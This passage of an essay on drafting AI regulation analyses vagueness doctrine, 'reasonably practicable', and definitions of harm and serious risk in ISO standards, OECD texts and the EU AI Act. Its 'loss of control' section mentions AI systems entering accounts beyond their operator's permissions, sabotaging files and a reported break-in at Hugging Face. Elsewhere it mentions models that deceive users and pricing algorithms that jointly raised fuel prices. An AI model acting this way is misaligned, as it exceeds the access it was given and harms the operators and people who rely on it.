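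Other assumptions can change the answer. If the table misclassifies an extra 5 per cent of cases and each mistake costs £100,000, its advantage falls by £5,000 a case, and the regulator needs 450 cases to recover the cost. If precedent from the first 20 decisions makes the meaning of "serious" so clear that later cases cost only £1,000 each, the total for 1,000 cases is £1.38 million, less than half the total with the table. At 150 cases a year, the table pays for itself after 16 months, so it never does if new triage systems force the regulator to rewrite it every year.

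Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can look up its content before they act. He separated this question of timing from how detailed a law should be. A single limit of 60 minutes for every patient is crude, but a table with a separate limit for each illness is just as much a bright-line rule. Someone who complains that rules ignore differences between patients may be objecting only to simple rules.

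### Transparency, accessibility and fit

The losses caused by a badly fitting rule are harder to estimate than the cost of drafting it. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) illustrates the problem with airline pilots. A regulator wants pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of training replacements. It considers three texts. The first bans pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday. The second bans anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables to show which combinations of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements disqualify a pilot.

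Diver judged such texts by three qualities. A text is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone in its audience accepts, accessible if people can apply it without too much effort, and congruent if its results fit the policy behind it. The birthday rule is highly transparent and accessible, but not very congruent. It is over-inclusive because it grounds healthy pilots of 61, and under-inclusive because it lets some unfit pilots of 55 keep flying. The tables may be much more congruent, but they take a lot of work to apply.

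The ban on unreasonable risk fits the policy only if its readers understand "unreasonable" as the regulator does. If one airline doctor considers the cost of replacing pilots and another considers only the passengers, they will ground different pilots. Diver therefore warned against judging a text by its wording alone, and suggested having a sample of readers apply it to the same cases. The rate at which they agree with one another measures transparency, the rate at which they agree with the regulator measures fit, and the time they take measures accessibility. He thought these measures expensive and imperfect. Still, it is useful to separate transparency from fit, because readers can all agree on the wrong answers.

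Exceptions raise the same trade-offs. The regulator might exempt pilots over 60 who are "reasonably healthy", which is vague, or those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, which is precise but has little to do with flying. It could also keep the word "unreasonable" and add a list of factors, such as age, alertness and experience. Diver expected little from such lists when the factors have no assigned weights.

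The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, has generally favoured precise rules. Diver, who wrote part of his article as a report for ACUS, thought the right degree of precision differs from rule to rule. Precision is worth more when violations are easy to hide, when disputes are numerous, or when a large and scattered staff enforces the rule. An open or intricate text is better when mistakes are costly and cases differ greatly. Diver also expected less transparent rules for licences than for prohibitions, because a licensing official has to predict the effects of something large and complicated. On this reasoning, a duty to report AI incidents should use transparent terms, since a company can easily hide an incident. A decision on whether to allow the release of a very capable model could rest on an open-ended norm, because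 such decisions are rare and each model raises new problems.

### Deliberate vagueness

Precise wording also removes less doubt than it seems to. Endicott's *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997) starts with an Ontario regulation that forbids taking a bullfrog in the Ottawa area if its tibia (shin bone) is shorter than five centimetres. The drafters presumably chose a number to avoid a phrase like "large bullfrog". But a frog may have one tibia above the limit and one below it, or a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. Endicott concluded that lawmakers can't eliminate vagueness, so judges must sometimes decide cases that the law doesn't settle and can't always treat like cases alike. He thought this was compatible with the rule of law, because settling unresolved disputes is itself an important duty of judges.

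Even if some vagueness is unavoidable, lawmakers need a further reason to add more on purpose. One reason is that a precise rule can be arbitrary. Suppose a law forbids chatbots to talk about suicide with anyone under 18 for more than ten minutes. It would cut off a good counselling service in the middle of a conversation, yet permit nine minutes of encouragement to self-harm. A duty to take "appropriate care" with such users would allow the counselling and forbid the encouragement. It would also be harder to evade. A company could get around the ten-minute limit by ending the conversation after nine minutes and starting a new one. Hart's argument that judges need discretion to adapt rules to new circumstances also supports the vague duty.

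Vague words also make it easier to pass a law. Diver noted that agreement is harder to reach when a rule has many authors with different values, so a legislature tends to choose terms like "unreasonable risk". This is a weaker reason for vagueness, because the disagreement passes to regulators and judges, whom the public may not have elected to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The main arguments against deliberate vagueness are that it denies fair notice to the people who have to obey the law and makes arbitrary enforcement easier. Fair notice is a reasonable chance to know what the law forbids before acting. Enforcement is arbitrary when, for example, an official applies a vague law to a company she dislikes and ignores the same conduct elsewhere. American courts can strike down a law on either ground under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which they derive from the constitutional guarantee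 of due process.

### A "serious potential risk of physical injury"

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this doctrine to a phrase that could easily appear in an AI law. Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm illegally. The maximum sentence was normally 10 years, but the Armed Career Criminal Act required at least 15 for offenders with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The Act's definition included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and other felonies involving "conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury" to somebody else. The government argued that this last phrase covered one of Johnson's earlier crimes, possession of a short-barrelled shotgun, but the Court struck the phrase down as too vague.

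It named two sources of uncertainty. One was how to estimate the risk of a crime. Earlier decisions required judges to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and how it would unfold, rather than consider what the offender had actually done. In an earlier case about attempted burglary, the majority had imagined a homeowner chasing the burglar and a violent struggle, while the dissent had imagined somebody shouting from a window and the burglar running away. Nothing in the Act showed which was more ordinary.

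It was also unclear how much risk was enough. The named crimes were the only basis for comparison, and they gave little help because the risk varies within each one. A burglar may enter an occupied house at night or an empty one by day, and an extortionist may threaten a beating or only send a letter threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret.

The Court accepted that each uncertainty might be tolerable by itself. An example with invented numbers shows why the combination is much worse. Suppose judges place the threshold for a serious risk anywhere between 5 and 10 per cent. If they agree on how risky each crime is, they can disagree only about crimes in that range. If each judge's estimate can also be up to three times too high or too low, they can disagree about any crime with a true risk between about 1.7 and 30 per cent.

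The Court's own record supported its conclusion. In nine years it had decided four cases about these words and used a different test each time it assessed the level of risk. Lower courts disagreed about what to consider. For the crime of conspiracy, some looked only at the danger of making the agreement, while others looked at the chance that the conspirators would carry it out. Some crimes were clearly risky, but the Court did not think this made the words clear enough. It recalled that it had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would obviously be unreasonable.

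Justice Alito pointed out in his dissent that the government had filled a 99-page appendix with laws that use similar language. If they were all void, he wrote, the decision would be "a nuclear explosion". The majority replied that almost none of these laws tie a term such as "substantial risk" to a confusing list of examples, and that almost all of them apply it to what a particular person did on a particular occasion. The majority did not generally doubt laws that apply the term this way.

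Alito would have upheld the Act by reading "conduct" in the same way, as what the offender had actually done. He imagined one crime that causes injury in 10 per cent of cases and another in 90 per cent. If judges look only at the ordinary case, they may exclude a dangerous instance of the first crime but count a harmless instance of the second. The majority answered that the Act refers to convictions, and that courts often can't reconstruct the facts of an old crime, especially after a guilty plea. Alito's reading would have removed the uncertainty about how to estimate risk but left the threshold as vague as before. He and the majority therefore agreed on the point that matters most for safety law, that a vague threshold is usually acceptable when a court applies it to real events.

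A duty to report an incident in which an AI system created a "substantial risk" of injury would resemble the laws that survived. A duty that applies to every model that "by its nature" presents such a risk would be more like the one that was struck down, because a regulator would have to imagine the ordinary use of a system that helps some people with homework and others with hacking. The drafter could reduce this difficulty by specifying which users, tools and safeguards to assume, even if she left "substantial" undefined.

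Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the decision to a similar text in *Sessions, Attorney General v. Dimaya* (2018). The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful resident with two burglary convictions, for a "crime of violence". Part of that term's definition covered any felony that by its nature involves "a substantial risk" of physical force against people or property. The Court struck this part down because courts had to imagine an ordinary case and apply a vague threshold to it. The text had no confusing list of examples, so a drafter can't fix this combination by deleting such a list.

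*Dimaya* also raised the issue of which laws need this much clarity. Deportation is a civil matter, and the Court had earlier tolerated more vagueness in civil laws because their penalties are usually milder. Four justices applied the strictest test anyway because deportation is a grave penalty. Justice Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote, saw no reason to single out deportation when many civil laws impose similarly severe penalties. The case did not settle how much clarity a company can demand when it faces only a fine, as a developer does under California's SB 53.

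### "Reasonably practicable" in British safety law

British law has relied for decades on a duty that looks just as vague. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), part of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner. The law required mine owners to make such roadways secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that it could not afford to support every roadway in its mines, but the Court of Appeal replied that only those needing support mattered. Lord Justice Asquith said an owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

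The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health and safety of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Breaking this duty is a crime, and an accused employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

Suppose a guard on a machine would halve each worker's annual risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If 100 people work with the machine for 20 years, the guard can be expected to prevent 0.1 deaths:

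100 × 20 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) = 0.1

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth £200,000. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, a guard that costs £300,000 would be rejected. Under the test in *Edwards*, the employer would probably have to install it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. A cost of £10 million would almost certainly be grossly disproportionate. Neither the Act nor the courts have fixed the ratio at which disproportion becomes gross.

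The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, set numerical limits around the vague part of the test. Its 2001 framework suggests that an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is generally intolerable for workers. For members of the public who bear a risk for the benefit of others, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in 1,000,000, a risk is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable if the employer has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The numbers are guidelines, but under them an employer cannot defend a very high risk simply by showing that safety is expensive.

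Three things have made this duty workable. Courts have interpreted the phrase since *Edwards*, so lawyers can compare a new case with old ones. Inspectors visit workplaces, explain what they expect and can order improvements before anybody gets hurt, so employers can learn more about what is required than the phrase alone tells them. The HSE also publishes guidance and approved codes of practice for particular industries and hazards. If the HSE prosecutes an employer that ignored a relevant code, the employer has to show that it complied with the law in some other way. A small firm can therefore follow the code without having to assess gross disproportion, while a chemical company with unusual equipment can show that different precautions meet the duty.

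AI regulators have only parts of this system. The European Commission has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but Europe's technical standards for AI are incomplete. Regulators also have little precedent to rely on, because SB 53 is new and the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. AI is harder to inspect than machinery, too. An inspector can often see that a machine has no guard, but she can't tell from a model's code whether it will deceive its users, and she may depend on the developer's own tests.

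The comparison that *Edwards* requires is also hard to make without records of past harm. Employers can estimate many workplace risks from decades of accident records. A hospital could collect similar records on delays that triage systems cause, so a duty to reduce those delays as far as reasonably practicable might work fairly soon. Nobody has such records for the chance that a new model will help someone to cause a catastrophe. Two honest experts could differ by a factor of a thousand in their estimates of that risk, and the phrase "gross disproportion" would do little to resolve their disagreement.

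### Six requirements applied to "loss of control"

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sets out six requirements for legal definitions, drawn mainly from European and American law. A definition must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it must be precise and understandable. It should also be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have. Finally, it should be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Schuett found that existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" were vague and covered many systems that need no regulation, such as programs that play games. He advised lawmakers to define the scope of a law by the technical approaches, applications or capabilities that cause a particular risk.

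His requirements can also apply to "loss of control", whose definition affects how many such events OpenAI has to admit to. The table compares two invented definitions. The broad one covers any action by an AI system that its operator did not authorise. The narrow one covers only entry by the system into a computer or account that is not on its operator's written list of permissions.

| Requirement | Origin, according to Schuett | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
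|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Principle of proportionality | Fails, because it covers a system that renames a file unasked | Does better, but covers some harmless visits |
| Not under-inclusive | Effectiveness | Misses little, unless the operator authorised everything | Fails, because it misses a system that sabotages files it may open |
| Precise | Legal certainty, vagueness doctrine | Fails, because it is unclear what "do whatever it takes" authorises | Largely succeeds |
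| Understandable | Legal certainty, vagueness doctrine | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Practicable | Good legislative practice | Doubtful, because someone has to work out what the operator meant | Succeeds if the operator keeps logs |
| Flexible | Good legislative practice | Succeeds | Doubtful, because future systems may do damage without entering any account |

Both definitions cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but they could produce very different totals over a year of testing. Neither meets all six requirements, and a regulator doesn't have to use the same one for every duty. The narrow definition would suit a duty to report to the state within 15 days, because a company could tell from its logs whether the duty applies. The broad one would suit a duty to investigate internally, because including a renamed file would take only a few minutes of an engineer's time.

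## Harm: definitions, lists and examples

Official definitions of "harm" differ considerably in which losses they count. A chatbot user's depression, a teacher's ruined reputation and a polluted river can each be a harm under one text but not another. Drafters also explain the word differently, from a single general sentence to long lists of examples, and each method tends to fail in a different way.

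### General definitions in technical standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish Guide 51, which gives advice on writing about safety in other standards. According to *Harm*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, the guide's 2014 definition of harm covers "injury or damage to the health of people" as well as damage to property or the environment. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses the same words, according to the Johner Institute.

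The 1999 edition of the guide began its definition of harm with "physical injury" instead of "injury". The wording was ambiguous because "physical" could describe only the injury or also the damage to health. If it described both, depression without bodily effects was not a harm. Removing "physical" resolved the ambiguity, but the definition still doesn't specify how long a low mood must last before it damages a person's health. Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, repeats the 1999 wording in full. A second Electropedia entry, adapted for another IEC guide, covers damage to "persons, property, and livestock" but not to the environment. Under that definition, an electric fence causes harm if it kills a cow but not if it kills a wild deer.

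Under ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, only harm to people counts. A driver-assistance system that steers into an empty parked van therefore causes no harm in this sense. Guide 51 permits this restriction. According to BSI's *Safety aspects*, the guide can apply to people only, to people and property, or to people, property and the environment.

General definitions have another weakness, which the Johner Institute describes for medical devices. Harm usually arises through a chain of causes, and every link can meet the definition. Suppose an insulin pump delivers a double dose. The patient's blood sugar drops, and she faints, breaks her hip and catches pneumonia in hospital. ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so two engineers can apply the definition of harm correctly and report different risks.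 One might assess the faint, which is fairly likely but mild, and the other the pneumonia, which is unlikely but grave.

None of these standards includes damage to reputation, or financial loss without property damage, in its definition of harm. Fraunhofer's *Harm* quotes a broader definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which concerns leaks of personal data. It covers "any adverse effects" on a person or an organisation, including social and financial ones. It would include identity theft, but also brief embarrassment over a leaked date of birth.

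### Lists of harms in the OECD's definitions and the AI Act

A drafter can instead list the kinds of harm that count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) does so in its definition of an "AI incident", which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* reproduces. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to one of four outcomes:

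- injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD sets a higher threshold for each outcome in a "serious AI incident". Harm to health must be serious or fatal, disruption must be both serious and irreversible, and violations of rights and harm to property, communities or the environment must be serious. An event that could have caused harm but did not is an "AI hazard".

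The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", in Article 3(49), closely follows the OECD's list for serious incidents but omits communities, labour rights and intellectual property. Where the OECD requires a serious violation of rights, the Act requires only "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The Act also requires an "incident or malfunctioning" of the system, whereas the OECD counts harm from ordinary use.

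Both texts use closed lists, so a harm of any other kind doesn't count, however great. The teacher whom a chatbot falsely accused of theft suffered a serious harm in the everyday sense. Under the Act, her case can count only if the accusation also breached a legal obligation that protects a fundamental right, such as her right to data protection. The OECD's list can cover more cases because it includes "communities", but that word is so vague that the list loses some of its advantage over a general definition.

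Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the term includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. The table compares the definitions of five kinds of harm that often lead to disputes.

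| Definition | Psychological | Economic | Reputational | To rights | To groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 (2014) and ISO 14971 | If it damages health | Only as damage to property | No | No | Only through harm to members or their property |
| ISO 26262 | If it damages health | No | No | No | Only through harm to members |
| OECD, AI incident | If it harms health | As harm to property, and perhaps to communities | Only through a violation of rights | Yes, including labour and intellectual property rights | Yes |
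| AI Act, serious incident | If it seriously harms health | As serious harm to property | Only through an infringement of rights | Yes | Not as a separate kind |
| AI Act, significant harm | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named | Yes for manipulation, unclear for exploitation |
| NIST, leaks of personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named | Organisations only |

The entry on groups in the "significant harm" row reflects a small difference in wording between two bans in Article 5. The ban on manipulative techniques covers significant harm to a person, another person or a group of persons, while the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, as Wiggin quotes it, covers only harm to "that person or another person".

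### The draft guidance on serious incidents

The European Commission published its draft guidance on 26 September 2025 and accepted comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law of July 2026 postponed the reporting duty and the other rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a list that Latvia's central bank updated after that law, still contains only the draft. The Commission has apparently not issued a final version, so it is unclear which of the draft's tests the final version will keep.

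The duty will also not apply to some systems already in use. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system that enters the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The draft explains "serious harm to a person's health" with a list of examples that doesn't claim to be complete. The harm "can include" a life-threatening illness or injury, a temporary or permanent impairment of the body, a stay in hospital or treatment to prevent such outcomes. It can also include a chronic disease, a serious psychological disease or harm to a foetus. An open list like this can cover new kinds of cases, but readers have to work out what its entries have in common, which is difficult here. A dislocated finger is a temporary impairment of the body, so a warehouse robot that dislocates a worker's finger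 seems to cause serious harm. A company can then hardly be sure whether a bad sprain also counts.

The Commission borrowed most of this list from guidance on medical devices. This saves work and keeps related laws consistent, but the wording may not suit AI systems. Some entries, such as a longer operation or a prolonged hospital stay, were clearly written for patients. Yet under the AI Act, providers of AI systems that are medical devices must report only infringements of fundamental rights, because the law on medical devices already covers injuries. The health list therefore applies to all the other high-risk systems. It works well for a falling lift, but less well for recruitment software that leaves rejected applicants anxious and unable to sleep.

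The draft has to explain what makes a disruption of critical infrastructure "serious" and "irreversible". Its examples of serious disruption include an imminent threat to life, the destruction of key infrastructure, and "disruption in social and economic activities", a phrase broad enough that it could cover minor events such as a cancelled football match. The tests of irreversibility are more specific. A disruption counts as irreversible if, for example, physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt, essential records such as patient data cannot be reliably restored, or a power substation or rail junction would take years to repair or replace.

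The draft gives "irreversible" a special meaning, roughly "very slow or costly to undo", because in ordinary English a substation that engineers replace after three years has suffered reversible damage. This is reasonable, since an authority that waits to see whether damage is permanent could wait forever. But a faulty program could black out a region for two weeks without meeting any of the draft's tests of irreversibility, if technicians then fully restore the power. Operators would usually have to report the blackout under other EU laws. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that where such laws apply, companies' reports under the AI Act cover only the effects on fundamental rights. The tests of irreversibility will therefore matter much less often than their length suggests.

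Under the property test, damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The cost of repair or the fall in value is not decisive, but it should in any case exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. If a robot crushes a €40 chair, the chair is useless and its whole value is lost, so both conditions are met. If a cooling fault shuts down a €500 million data centre for a month and costs €20 million to repair, the damage is only 4 per cent of the price, which is below the minimum. The purchase price can also be out of date or missing. For a house bought for €20,000 in 1970, the minimum is €1,000 whatever the house is worth today, and an inherited painting may have no purchase price at all.

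The draft adds other factors, such as cultural importance, livelihoods and effects on the surrounding area. A footnote also recommends considering the scale and monetary value of a harm. An official could use these to disregard the chair, but the draft's minimum would still exclude the data centre.

The draft sets a higher threshold than the Act for reporting infringements of fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require the infringement to be serious, but under the draft only those that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" are reportable. (The Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.) The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. This is another case of Fuller's conflict between wording and purpose, and the Commission favours purpose. Its reading moves the Act closer to the OECD's wording, but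 "on a large scale" is a different condition from "serious". Suppose a face recognition system causes the police to jail an innocent woman for a month. The interference with her rights is serious, but it affects only one person. Freshfields takes the draft to exclude issues that are "one-off or minor", which would exclude her case because it is one-off.

Worked examples can make such tests easier to apply, but they can also mislead. To illustrate indirect causation, the draft describes a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks a person as unreliable, so that a lender refuses a loan. The example shows only that a human decision between the system's error and the loss doesn't break the causal link. One refused loan hardly meets the condition of large scale, but a bank's lawyer could easily conclude from the example that the bank's supplier has to report every such mistake.

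### "Significant harm" in Article 5

The meaning of "significant harm" already matters in practice. According to Legal 500, the Article 5 bans have applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines give factors for assessing significant harm rather than a definition. Arthur Cox lists these as the severity of the harm, its context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, its duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected.

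Officials can use these factors as a reminder of what to consider, but the factors have no weights, which was Diver's complaint about such lists. Suppose 200 teenagers lose an hour of sleep every night for a year because of a game with an AI-driven reward system. One official may find the harm significant because the teenagers are vulnerable and it lasts so long, while another may find that it isn't significant because it is mild and the teenagers will recover. Severity is also one of the factors, so officials must already be able to judge how bad a harm is before they can apply them.

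The guidelines also contain many examples. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* describes one in which a game uses personalised rewards to keep children playing, which can cause lasting harms including addiction, health issues, poor results at school and social difficulties. This example is helpful because it shows that "significant harm" can include losses that a safety engineer using Guide 51 would probably ignore. Other examples are circular. One in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* concerns background sounds or images that make users anxious and influence their behaviour "to the point of creating significant harm". It illustrates a manipulative technique but doesn't show how much anxiety is significant.

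The European Commission used consumer law to interpret a related condition, that a manipulative technique must "materially distort" a person's behaviour. This means the technique leads the person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Consumer law assesses this for an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and attentive. That standard suits an advertisement that everybody sees, but a chatbot can adapt its message to one lonely or gullible person. The Commission therefore allows authorities to consider specific individuals when the average person is a poor guide. This makes the test fairer to vulnerable people, but makes it harder for developers to predict whose weaknesses will count.

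### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

Some cases remain hard under all these definitions. The three below all involve AI systems, but only the third system is clearly high-risk under the AI Act. To compare the definitions, we assume that the reporting duty applies to all three.

Suppose a 30-year-old man spends four hours every evening with a companion chatbot designed to be affectionate. After a year, he has stopped seeing his friends and sleeps badly whenever the service is down. He still does his job well and says he is happier than before.

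Under Guide 51, ISO 14971 and ISO 26262, the case depends on whether his dependence or lost sleep damages his health. The same question arises under the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which includes harm from using a system. Under the Commission's draft on serious incidents in the AI Act, a psychological disease is serious if it keeps a person from significant life activities. The man can work, but an assessor might well consider friendship a significant activity.

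The Act's wording creates a bigger obstacle. In the draft, an incident is an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and a malfunction is a failure to perform as intended. The developer intended the chatbot to be affectionate, so on this reading the man could become severely ill without any incident or malfunction. The list of reporting deadlines in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* mentions mental as well as physical health, but adding the word "mental" would not remove this obstacle, because an event has to count as an incident or malfunction before its effect on health is considered.

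Article 5 covers psychological harm, and the Commission's guidelines mention advertisements that exploit users' emotional dependency. But the ban applies only if the developer also used a prohibited technique or exploited a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Loneliness may not count as such a vulnerability. The developer could also claim that the chatbot engages only in "lawful persuasion", which Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains is likely if a system operates transparently, facilitates free and informed consent and complies with the relevant laws.

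"Harm" is vague in this case because dependence comes in degrees. Nearly everyone would see harm in a user who forgets to eat, but hardly anyone would see it in a user who chats for ten minutes a day. A regulator could choose a cut-off, such as a month of lost sleep. The man and his sister also disagree about values. He thinks his life has improved, she thinks he is wasting it, and a sleep diary can't show who is right. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions in November 2026 as a possible topic for its work.

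### Three euros from ten million drivers

Suppose the pricing systems of several petrol station chains react to one another and raise the price of petrol by half a cent a litre, without any agreement between the chains. Ten million drivers each buy 600 litres a year. Each loses €3, and together they lose €30 million:

10,000,000 × 600 × €0.005 = €30,000,000

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) reports that fuel-pricing algorithms in Germany raised prices in this way.

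ISO 26262 excludes the loss because nobody's health suffers. Guide 51 and ISO 14971 probably exclude it too, since a driver who pays €3 too much loses money but suffers no damage to property. The OECD's phrase "harm to property, communities or the environment" is broader, so the case could count as an ordinary AI incident. Whether it counts as a serious incident depends on whether the harm must be serious for each driver or for all of them together.

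The property test in the Commission's draft was plainly written for damaged objects. A driver who overpays for fuel can still use their property as intended, and half a cent is less than 0.3 per cent of the price of a €1.80 litre. The AI Act's category of "widespread infringement", which covers unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of people in several countries, looks more suitable for small losses spread over many people. But under the draft, a widespread infringement has to be reported only if it is also a serious incident, so the drivers' losses would still have to qualify as one.

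The draft's test for causation is also a problem. Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. If any one chain had switched off its system, the others might have kept prices just as high, in which case no single system passes the test. Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the draft assumes one system and one event for each incident. They want it to state that unexpected behaviour can arise from interactions between several systems.

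Financial harm counts under Article 5, and the Commission's factors include scale and cumulative effects. But the drivers pay more because petrol costs more everywhere, and no system has manipulated them.

The main problem here is that "serious harm" can mean serious harm to somebody or serious harm in total. The case clearly doesn't count as serious harm on the first reading, but it has a good claim to on the second. A drafter can resolve the ambiguity by stating which total counts and setting a threshold, such as €10 million in a year. People could still disagree about values. If 3,000 people lose €10,000 each, the total is also €30 million, but many people would consider that much worse.

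### A slower ambulance

Suppose ambulances in a county used to reach villages in 10 minutes and the main town in 20. An AI dispatch system, which counts as high-risk under the AI Act, changes both times to 15 minutes, as its designers intended. A woman in one of the villages has a stroke and permanently loses the use of her left hand. Her doctors are certain that she would have recovered if the ambulance had come in 10 minutes. In the town, some patients now recover who would not have before.

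Her injury is serious damage to health under every definition that covers health, but people can dispute whether the system harmed her. It did compared with the old waiting times, but if the baseline is equal waiting times for everyone, it only withdrew an advantage she had no right to. Guide 51, ISO 14971, ISO 26262 and the OECD's definitions don't specify which comparison to make.

The causal test in the Commission's draft does not clearly settle this. It compares what happened with what would have happened without the incident or malfunction, but here the system did exactly what it was meant to do. The draft also describes a malfunction as a failure to achieve the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation, so the provider in effect chooses the baseline. A provider that promises 15 minutes has no malfunction to report, while one that promises 10 minutes for villages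 does.

The villagers could try to argue under the fundamental rights provision that the change discriminates against them. The townspeople could have made the same complaint about the old system. Neither side can use Article 5, because the system doesn't manipulate anyone.

The draft explicitly mentions a baseline only for environmental harm, where it adopts a list of factors from an EU directive on environmental crime. The first factor is the baseline condition of the affected environment. Scientists can measure a river's condition last year and perhaps estimate its condition before the first factory opened, but measurement can't determine which of the two a polluter should have to preserve.

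Part of the trouble with the ambulance is another ambiguity, since "harmed" can mean "made worse off than before" or "made worse off than she was entitled to be". A drafter can specify which, but the choice is a matter of values, and a compromise of 12 minutes for the villages would not end the disagreement. A reporting rule can avoid the dispute by fixing the comparison in advance, for example by requiring a report whenever the average wait in any district rises by more than two minutes in a year. Villagers and townspeople could apply that rule in the same way, although only the villagers would call the increase a harm.

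## Serious risk: severity classes and probability bands

Even if a rule defines which losses count as harm, it may apply only when the risk of harm is "serious". Safety engineers usually rate how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, then combine the two ratings in a table called a risk matrix. Product inspectors, car manufacturers and the US military all use such tables. A matrix makes it easier to see why two assessors disagree, but the result can depend on how an assessor describes the hazard as well as on how dangerous the product is.

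### The definition in EU product law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, covers most consumer products other than food and medicines. It defines a serious risk as one that, based on a risk assessment, "is considered to require rapid intervention by the market surveillance authorities", the national bodies that check products on sale. This definition looks circular, because an inspector deciding which risks require rapid intervention would naturally choose the serious ones.

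The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)346* (2021), required the combination of a harm's probability and severity to call for rapid intervention. The final text doesn't mention this combination, but the change makes little difference because the Regulation defines "risk" as the same combination. Neither version specifies how much probability or severity is enough.

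The definition includes risks whose effects are not immediate, so a toxic paint can pose a serious risk even if nobody falls ill for ten years. But the definition is circular unless the risk assessment gives inspectors a test that doesn't depend on the word "serious".

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which binds national authorities, has set that test since December 2024. It replaced the method in the European Commission's *Risk Assessment Guidelines for Consumer Products* (2019) but kept most of it, including its central table. Authorities use the method when they report dangerous products through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. They must alert the other member states if they act against a product that poses a serious risk, but may choose whether to do so for lower risks.

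### A hammer with a weak head

An authority first describes a harm scenario, the sequence of events that leads from a defect to an injury. It then assigns the injury to one of four severity levels:

- Level 1 normally needs only first aid.
- Level 2 may need a visit to hospital, with a more or less complete recovery within six months.
- Level 3 normally requires a hospital stay and affects the person for more than six months, or causes a permanent loss of function.
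- Level 4 is or could be fatal, or leads to more than approximately 10 per cent disability.

Next, the authority estimates the probability of each step in the scenario and multiplies these probabilities. The table gives the level of risk. Each row covers probabilities up to the limit of the row above it.

| Probability during the product's lifetime | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
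| Above 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1/10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1/100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1/1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1/10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Above 1/100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Above 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Below 1/1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

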